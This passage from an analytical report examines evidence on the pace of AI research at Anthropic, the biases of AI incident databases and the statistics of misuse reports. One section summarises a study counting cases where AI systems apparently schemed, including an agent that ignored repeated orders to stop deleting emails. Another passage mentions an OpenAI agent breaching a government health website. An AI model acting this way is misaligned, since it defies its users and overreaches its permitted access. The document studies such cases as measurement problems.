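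The redactions affect the estimate of AI's share more than the estimate of the pace. METR published a chart of AECI scores that dprkay was able to refit. But the 80 per cent is a subjective guess, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are redacted. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion on it.

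METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free AI tokens from the company. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it might also be biased against criticising redactions, because it could lose access to companies in future if it did so.

### A one-time jump

Mythos Preview may have been a one-time jump for Anthropic's models, after which progress continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation, but that the unreleased models are evidence against it because they kept improving quickly after the jump. METR also found that these newer models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

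A jump could still explain part of the acceleration. When dprkay refitted METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change in slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Delaying the change in slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. If the ratio without a jump is 1.9, roughly 70 to 77 per cent of the increase in slope remains after allowing for a jump. These rough refits have no confidence intervals, and dprkay, who had Claude draw the charts, warns that the error bars on the scores are very large.

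The most obvious cause of a jump would be an unusually large training run. METR's finding on training compute makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out for a single model. Total training compute could have grown at its usual rate while Mythos Preview received more than its share and Opus 4.7 received less. Anthropic hasn't published the amount of compute used for each model, which would settle the question.

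dprkay's trend for Anthropic's smaller models rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for Mythos. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones indefinitely. Anthropic may be training them on the output of Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly and then slow down. An analyst who included many such models in a fit could mistake this temporary catch-up for a lasting increase in the pace of research.

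### Late gains from reasoning models

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic accelerated because it was late in making the gains that OpenAI had made from reasoning models in 2024. If so, Anthropic followed the industry's earlier acceleration by about a year, and this could have happened without AI speeding up research.

Epoch AI's list of record scores on its public index fits this account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set every record from August 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic took the lead in June with Claude Fable 5. METR's lower figure for all developers also fits, since a company that is catching up accelerates more than the industry as a whole.

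However, catching up can explain only a limited amount of Anthropic's progress. A line fitted to the seven public records from October 2025 to June 2026 rises by about 18 points a year. If a point on the AECI is worth about the same as a point on the public index, Anthropic was gaining on the frontier by 11 points a year. To do so for a year without taking the lead, it would have had to start about 11 points behind, which is roughly nine months of progress at 15 points a year.

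METR's time horizons show no such lag. Doubling every four months from the June 2025 level would have put the frontier at about 4 hours in November, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours. But METR's tasks are mostly programming, which suits Claude models, so Anthropic could have been further behind in other subjects, such as mathematics.

If Anthropic started late, it should also improve at about the pace of OpenAI's reasoning models, apart from any initial jump. OpenAI's score rose from 150.3 with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That is about 21 points a year, with a range of about 15 to 27 given the uncertainty in the two scores. Anthropic's rate is higher, at 29 points a year, but its range of about 23 to 43 overlaps with OpenAI's. Late gains from reasoning models therefore remain a plausible explanation for part of the acceleration, particularly in late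 2025.

### A self-reinforcing loop

Better AI may also be speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's figures to estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters involved now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

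The 1.7 figure follows from METR's estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, to the old pace, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4 per cent.

Such a surprise is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the forecast. To raise a probability from 4 per cent to 50 per cent, the evidence must be 24 times as likely when the effect is that large as when it isn't. METR's estimate alone is probably not such strong evidence, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. The group also drew on other evidence, including Anthropic's figures on automation, but says METR's report influenced it most.

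A faster pace alone doesn't show that the loop reinforces itself, because AI could double the speed of research and then keep it there. Progress keeps accelerating only if the loop is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this loop into steps and considers how much METR's findings reveal about each.

The step from capability to research labour has the most new support. Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress in one year, and the useful research labour they supplied seems to have grown much more than Davidson expected from a gain of that size.

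There is less evidence on whether extra labour leads to more research overall. Computing power could limit the gains, because it is needed to test ideas. METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster, but they don't rule out a limit at several times today's pace, which Davidson considers more plausible.

The evidence for the last step, from research effort to capability, is indirect. If AI didn't supply much extra labour, Anthropic must have got more progress out of each unit of effort, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. Davidson concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is now more likely but far from certain, and is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project.

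A more direct test would be to check whether the slope has kept rising since October 2025. dprkay suspects that it has, with progress at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and about twice the old pace by the autumn, a rise from 22.5 to 30 points a year. If scores typically vary by 2 points by chance and a new model arrives every 1.5 months, each half of the year provides four models. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is then about 10 points a year, larger than the 7.5-point difference. Two years of data would provide eight models in each period, which would reduce the error to 3.5 points and make the change just detectable.

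Forecasts depend heavily on when in 2026 the acceleration happened, which a single year of AECI scores can't establish. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, its median date for fully automated research was February 2027. When they also assumed a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

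If AI has doubled the pace of progress overall, Cotra argues, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows through larger training runs and through better methods, which extract more from the same computing power. Suppose training compute supplied a share c of the earlier growth and hasn't sped up. To double the total, growth from better methods has to be faster by a factor of

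(2 − c)/(1 − c)

This is 2.5 if c is one-third and 3 if c is one-half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and growth in computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the multiple needed today at perhaps 10, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

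Cotra's result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But the agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour and the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack.

The calculation also assumes that Anthropic didn't increase its computing power for experiments any faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, because researchers who can test more ideas have more use for computing power. METR excluded faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that finding doesn't settle how much computing power went into experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

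Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With this adjustment, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

AI's share of any speedup depends partly on how an analyst divides the credit. Suppose AI doubles research labour relative to its old trend, Anthropic doubles its experiment compute to match, and software progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast, so one method credits AI with 46 per cent of the increase. The extra compute alone would have made it 1.37 times as fast, so another method credits compute with 37 per cent and AI with the remaining 63 per cent. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made compute more useful, AI indirectly caused the whole increase.

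The distinction matters for forecasts because the supply of computing power is limited. If half of the effect depends on buying more chips, Anthropic can't keep it growing through better AI alone. The distinction also matters for regulation. Tadepalli argues that the large role of experiment compute is a reason for rules that restrict that compute.

Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it. One ranked it first, and the other put it in the top two. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Given this disagreement and the redactions, METR's 80 per cent is best treated as an informed opinion with wide uncertainty.

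### Measures of automation

Data on how researchers work can provide evidence about what is causing acceleration, which capability scores can't. In September 2026, Anthropic published a graph of its research tasks by level of automation, including the monthly share of work that Claude led. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated these trends and projected full automation of research in late 2027, close to the dates from several of their other methods.

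That extrapolation is fragile because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. The mix of tasks can also change. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks and Claude leads 20 of them. If Claude makes small experiments so easy to run that staff add 80 new ones for it to lead, its share rises from 20 to 56 per cent, although people still lead the same 80 tasks. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

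OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers spend on AI. By dprkay's reading, daily spending by the 90th-percentile researcher roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 (probably at list prices). The increase shows how quickly use is growing, but not how much researchers gain from it, since some of the spending goes to failed attempts.

The larger claims about productivity imply very large time savings. If AI instantly did the work that takes up half of a researcher's time and gave no help with the rest, the researcher would finish twice as fast. A 12-fold speed-up would require AI to save 92 per cent of the time.

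The amount of code that engineers produce is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

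Tests on fixed tasks avoid some of these problems. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another test measures how much each new model can speed up the same training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results show that models can do important parts of the work, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

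Staff surveys address the size of the benefit directly, but people are poor judges of it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which matters in a small survey.

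METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based its agreement on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that AI could substantially accelerate research long before fully automating it. Asking survey respondents only whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect this acceleration.

Answers also depend on whether people are estimating speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, and these add more to speed than to value. The respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. That suggests growth, but they gave both estimates at the same time, so the earlier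 one relied on memory.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such claims more precisely. AI speeds up labour fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to keep it or to give it up and have all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. A survey using this definition would at least measure the quantity that Cotra's calculation requires.

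### Data that would separate the explanations

A jump, a late start and a self-reinforcing loop could all have contributed to the acceleration, but they imply different things about the next year or two.

| Explanation | Anthropic's future pace | Other companies | Most useful missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | Returns to about 15 points a year | No matching change | Training compute for each model |
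| Late gains from reasoning models | Slows to the industry's pace | No new acceleration | Rivals' models, including unreleased ones, scored on the AECI's benchmarks |
| Self-reinforcing loop | Keeps rising | Speed up as they automate research | Progress in better methods, month by month, and the inputs behind it |

A further rise in the slope could take two years to detect, which is too long to wait. Anthropic could learn more by randomly assigning some research projects to use its newest model and others to use one from a year earlier, then comparing how long they take to reach a given result. This experiment would measure the effect on labour within weeks, without relying on people's impressions of their own speed. Anthropic could also vary the computing power for each project to test how soon a shortage cancels out the benefit.

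Some of the missing data already exist. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but could not describe them publicly. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, though it wasn't confident of this. An outside reviewer who saw the same figures every few months could compare changes in research methods with the dates when staff received each new model. If AI is driving the acceleration, progress should speed up after those dates, once researchers have learned to use the model and new training runs have finished.

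## Counts of AI incidents

Benchmark scores and company data show how fast AI is improving, but not whether it is doing more harm. For that, analysts usually turn to public databases of AI incidents. The two best-known databases both depend on news coverage, and they show different trends.

### How an event becomes a count

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a nonprofit, relies mainly on human contributors, who submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and on editors, who decide whether each submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. An incident is an alleged harm or near miss in which AI played a part. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small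 group of people happens to read.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated stories. Software then compares each new summary with existing entries to find duplicates. It gathers articles on an event for only four days, so a story that returns to the news a week later will probably become a second entry.

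The hazard category in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is broad. On 10 November 2026, it included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. The monitor also dates entries by news coverage, so one entry dated 9 November 2026 describes exam cheating that schools detected in 2023. AIID gives the date of the event, though its editors may add the entry years later.

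The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify about 1,600 incidents from AIID by risk, cause and severity, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*. It is therefore not an independent count, but it can show changes in the mix of incidents. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, video or voices, so deepfakes make up much of the AIID total.

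None of these databases has a natural unit for counting incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists unresolved questions about when an incident begins and ends and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. A British think tank published a study of nearly 700 cases in which AI systems ignored or deceived their users, and the OECD monitor logged the whole study as one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

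### What the totals show

AIID's yearly totals have grown quickly, but their percentage growth rate has not risen. According to figures from Stanford's annual AI Index, quoted by the security firm RockCyber, AIID had 233 incidents for 2024, up 56 per cent on the year before, and 362 for 2025, up 55 per cent. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, gives similar growth of 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Chance could still be hiding a moderate acceleration. If the incidents are independent, the growth multiple for 2025 could be from 28 per cent below to 37 per cent above that for 2024.

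Editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. An analyst should therefore compare totals recorded the same length of time after each year ended, as with disease counts when cases are reported late.

More recent figures come from quarterly posts by an AIID editor. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers entries 1153 to 1253. The table continues the series with Atherton's roundups from February 2026, May and August. The last row uses the highest entry number on the database's home page in mid-November.

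| Period when editors added the entry | New entries | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | about 60 |

The pace was flat for nine months and then rose sharply. But at least 15 of the 148 entries for May to July concern AI-generated media in Kosovo. Atherton, an editor, had seen reports of fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local news. Without those 15 entries, the increase over the previous quarter falls from 36 to 22 per cent, and from 2.4 standard errors to 1.5, so one editor's research project can determine whether the increase is statistically significant.

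These entries are also a poor guide to when harm occurred. Of the first 122 in the May–July batch, only 41 describe events from those three months. Another 31 describe events from earlier in 2026, 47 describe events from before 2026, and three have no date.

The OECD monitor is much larger. In about May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 incidents and hazards in it, and by mid-November the total was 19,051. Whether the pace changed over that period depends on which September total is right. One version of the OECD page had 17,629 entries, the newest from 14 September, while another OECD page had 17,048, the newest from 16 September. If the first total is right, the monitor added about 23 entries a day both before and after September, but if the second is right, the pace rose from about 19 a day to 34.

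The monitor's home page also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by the amount of AI news partly corrects for media attention, but the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies a similar correction to 14 themes and finds that some gained share, some lost it and others were prominent only at times. Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, a surge in deepfake stories lowers the share of health stories even if health incidents are as frequent as before.

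The monitor's series also has a break in November 2024, when the OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models. The OECD is reclassifying earlier entries with the new method, which should remove the break if it has kept all the stories the old method rejected.

### Four reasons for a count to rise

A recorded count is the product of four factors:

Recorded incidents = E × r × p × q

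The count of incidents in a database is the product of exposure (E), the number of incidents per use (r), the chance that somebody notices an incident and recognises AI's part in it (p), and the chance that a noticed incident reaches the database (q). On a logarithmic scale, the count's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of these four factors, so we can't tell from the count alone which one rose.

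In a hypothetical example, AI use doubles, greater press attention makes each incident 50 per cent more likely to be recorded, and the risk of an incident per use falls by 40 per cent.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Multiple | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 200 million | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| Chance of being noticed | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 0 |
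| Chance of being recorded | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 36 | 1.8 | +0.59 |

The database shows an 80 per cent rise, but actual incidents rose by only 20 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,200, and each use became much safer. The count would have been the same if use had stayed level and each use had become 20 per cent more dangerous.

The chances p and q can't exceed 100 per cent, so they can't drive growth forever, but they start so low that they could do so for years. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an incident must pass to enter a database, from detection of the harm to fitting the database's definition, and note that the biases at each stage multiply. If half of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, one in 64 enters the database. If that share rises to 60 per cent, one in 21 does, and the count triples.

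The same biases affect which incidents are counted. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral will probably pass every stage, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, even if it harms far more people.

### Separating use from risk

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from risk for one kind of harm. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

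The estimate is based mainly on OpenAI's figures. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it graded how well successive models responded. The estimate extends these rates to other companies' chatbots in proportion to their web traffic.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
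| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Poor responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Total harm rose 1.7-fold between the two years while each conversation became safer, but comparing only the yearly totals misses a more important change, the fall in harm during the second half of 2025. The estimate assumes that 60 per cent of responses were poor until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. If the number of users grew steadily through the year, poor responses reached about 640,000 in July and fell by four-fifths to about 130,000 in December.

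The estimate of exposure is weak because it uses a single measurement from October 2025 for both years, so it reflects only growth in users. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure. With their model, they estimated a 59 per cent chance that exposure rose while risk per use fell, and a 10 per cent chance that exposure rose and risk per use did not fall. They left the rest unclassified.

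The increase would have looked far more alarming if the researchers had counted raw entries. In the OECD monitor, the number of entries that matched the question rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Comparing two databases

Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases two registers have both missed from how much the registers overlap, a method called capture–recapture. If one list has n₁ incidents, the other has n₂ and they share m, the estimated total is

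N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 300, and 60 are in both. The first database lists 60 of the second's 300, or 20 per cent. If its 200 incidents are also 20 per cent of all incidents, there were 1,000 in total.

When there are few incidents, the estimate depends on one or two matches. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts linked to chatbots in AIID, and three in the OECD monitor. The estimated total would be six if all three were among the six, nine if only two were, and 18 if only one was. Missing a match between two entries for the same event would therefore inflate the estimate considerably.

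A larger problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, although both databases draw on largely the same news. Suppose 200 of 1,000 incidents are newsworthy, and each database records half of those and 2 per cent of the others. Each then lists about 116 incidents, they share about 50, and the formula gives a total of only about 270.

The estimated trend can be wrong too. If journalists become more interested the following year and 300 of the 1,000 incidents are newsworthy, the estimate rises by a third, to about 360, with no change in the number of incidents. The method would work better with lists compiled in different ways, such as news reports and an AI company's own logs.

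### The count of scheming incidents

The study that the OECD monitor logged as one entry, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), used posts on X (formerly Twitter) rather than news reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for screenshots and shared chat logs in which AI systems appeared to scheme, meaning they covertly pursued goals their users or developers did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* also included behaviour that might lead to scheming, such as an agent ignoring repeated orders to stop deleting emails.

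The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the other 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

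The study compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two wider groups of posts to check whether people were simply talking more about AI.

| | First month | Last month | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |

If growing discussion raised the number of recorded incidents in proportion, it would explain a factor of 1.7, or about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 2.9 is good evidence that something besides general discussion had changed, and the daily counts differ far too much for chance to explain.

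That factor still combines the amount of use with the risk per use. Several popular AI agents came out during those months, including the OpenClaw framework in November. If the use of agents tripled, the risk per use didn't rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figures for use and can't rule out that reporting habits changed. Software developers who began using agents may also have posted better evidence than ordinary chatbot users, which would raise the share of posts that qualified.

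Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the cut-off for being counted, so a slight shift in how the model scored posts could also change the total a great deal. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement), but such a small test can't show whether the model's errors stayed the same as the posts changed. Some screenshots may also be fake, and some apparent scheming may be a simple mistake.

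Other lists are far shorter. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. AIID's May–July 2026 batch lists 11 incidents under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse combined.

The rapid growth doesn't seem to have lasted. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned summary, puts the think tank's count at 306 in July 2026, up 94 per cent from June. June's count was therefore about 158, half the count for the month to 12 March. If the earlier growth had continued, July's count would have been about 2,000. An analyst who saw only June and July would report that incidents had nearly doubled, although July's count was no higher than late winter's. The summary doesn't say whether the think tank had changed its searches or scoring, so the dip may not be real either.

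### Mandatory reporting

When a law starts requiring companies to report incidents, the chance that an incident is recorded rises abruptly. Mengesha and colleagues describe the rules as of May 2026. The EU AI Act requires companies that provide or use high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and it requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 covers only a handful of frontier developers and is limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act will be similarly narrow when it takes effect in 2027.

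Suppose 100 incidents happen every month and a database records 10 per cent of them from the news. A reporting law comes into force in stages. It first covers industries with 20 per cent of the incidents, then 50 per cent, and finally all of them, and companies report 70 per cent of covered incidents. The database's monthly count rises from 10 to 22, then 40, then 70. Each increase is larger than the last, although the number of incidents stays the same.

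Growth in an incident count is much easier to interpret once the database catches most incidents. If a database catches 10 per cent of incidents, better coverage alone could raise its count tenfold, but at 70 per cent it could raise the count by at most 43 per cent. The larger count is also less noisy, with a relative standard error about 2.6 times smaller.

Officials can link the old and new series by running both for a year or more, as health statisticians did when they classified the same deaths under two systems. They also need to allow for the temporary surge that faster reporting can cause. The EU's reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, while news of an incident may take months to reach a database.

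The public may not see these reports. The EU rules don't require authorities to combine or publish them, and SB 53 doesn't require public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues therefore expect little extra public data. Governments could have the more reliable series while outside researchers still depend on the news. More breaks in the data are also likely as other countries adopt their own rules. In November 2026, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website.

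### Count and severity

Each entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) adds one to the total, however much harm it describes. Its entries for May to July 2026 include a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users, and a deadly American strike, reportedly involving an AI targeting system, on an Iranian primary school.

When a few events cause most of the harm, the number of incidents and the total harm can change independently. In November 2026, AIID added a Taiwanese romance scam whose organisers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. If a year had 361 other incidents that harmed ten people each, the scam would account for 85 per cent of the victims but less than 0.3 per cent of the incidents. Without a case that large, the next year could have 50 per cent more incidents but far less harm.

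Adding up victims creates a different problem, because the trend can depend on how an analyst reads a few entries. When Mengesha and colleagues counted victims of harmful chatbot responses about self-harm in AIID, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that summarised many cases, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

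It is better to count incidents separately by severity. The MIT AI Risk Repository rates incidents in the AI Incident Database on a scale with 13 categories of harm and also sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk levels. The share at the highest level, "unacceptable", has risen every year since 2022 and reached 4 per cent in 2025. That would be about 14 of the year's 362 incidents, and chance could move a count that small by about four in either direction. The Act's levels also reflect how people use a system, not how much harm it did.

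The most severe band will usually contain the fewest incidents, however, so an acceleration there is especially hard to detect. Even a doubling of growth from 50 to 100 per cent a year is only just detectable with yearly counts of 200, 300 and 600.

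## Reports of misuse

Reports of misuse depend on search effort, meaning how many people and programs look for abuse and where they look, whereas incident databases depend mainly on the news. A platform that scans twice as many files will usually report more abuse, even if offenders behave as before. In the four-factor breakdown of incident counts, extra searching raises the chance that somebody notices a case. *Nine years of bugs* (2018), a review by the security firm NCC Group of software flaws its staff had found, warns that a fall in the number of flaws found could simply mean that the firm's consultants were busy.

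### Child sexual abuse material

US companies that learn of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. By NCMEC's count, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The total grew 14-fold and then 22-fold, so it accelerated even on a logarithmic scale.

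About three-quarters of the rise in 2025 came from Amazon, which had scanned images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. The scan produced 1,098,047 reports. After staff reviewed the matches, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.6 per cent as false positives.

Amazon said none of this material was AI-generated. The reports caused confusion because the reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Companies tick it for AI-made images, text prompts that ask for such images, and real photographs in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times described the 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of the year as a flood of AI-made images, although 380,000 of them were Amazon's. The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse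 Content in AI Training Data* (2026) appeared six months later.

Growth in reports from everyone other than Amazon may have sped up or slowed down in 2025, depending on how Amazon labelled its 2024 reports. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000. If none of Amazon's 2024 reports carried the AI label, growth slowed from 14-fold in 2024 to sixfold in 2025. But Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those carried the label, reports from everyone else grew elevenfold in 2025, from about 36,000 to 400,000, after growing about eightfold the year before.

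The 400,000 reports are also a mixture. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks most of them down:

- 145,000 concern users who altered abuse images with AI tools.
- 133,000 don't contain enough information to show what role AI played.
- 30,000 concern attempts to generate abuse images from an uploaded picture and a prompt.
- 12,000 concern material in training data.
- 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made images.
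- 3,000 concern other abuse, such as grooming by chatbot.

These add up to about 330,000, which leaves about 70,000 outside the breakdown. The category closest to what the newspapers described, AI-made images that users generated or possessed, makes up less than 0.5 per cent of the original 1.5 million.

Part of the remaining rise may still reflect more misuse. Companies other than Amazon filed about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, so they must have filed nearly 300,000 in the second half. Without the same breakdown for each half, nobody can tell whether offenders were more active or a few companies had started using new scanners.

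The 2026 total could be misleading in the opposite direction. Amazon says it has improved its scanning to cut false positives, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* confirms that the company's reports got better early in the year. If everyone else reports as before, the total will drop by more than two-thirds without any drop in abuse. But Newsroom America reports that OpenAI released a free detection tool for vetted organisations in November 2026, which should help them find more abuse material.

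Reports of child sex trafficking show how a new law can create an apparent acceleration. The REPORT Act, which Congress passed in 2024, requires platforms to report trafficking as well as abuse images. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023, about 25,000 in 2024 (when the law applied for only part of the year) and 105,877 in 2025, so the count roughly tripled and then more than quadrupled. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and considers the new figures a more realistic picture of a crime that was already occurring.

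The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit, counts only material that its own analysts have assessed. The table compares NCMEC's totals with those in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The 2024 figures for all items and for still images are calculated from IWF's two-year total of 15,036.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC, all AI-linked reports | 67,000 | 1.5 million | 22 |
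| NCMEC, without Amazon's 2025 reports | 67,000 | about 400,000 | 6 |
| IWF, reports with realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | 2.5 |
| IWF, AI-made images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | 1.15 |
| IWF, videos only | 13 | 3,443 | 265 |
| IWF, still images only | 6,994 | 4,586 | 0.66 |

Confirmed material therefore grew far more slowly than NCMEC's reports, and the number of still images fell by a third. The IWF says its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public sends in. New open-source video models came out in 2025, and offenders may have switched from stills to videos. The fall in stills and the rise in videos could also partly reflect analysts spending more of their time on videos.

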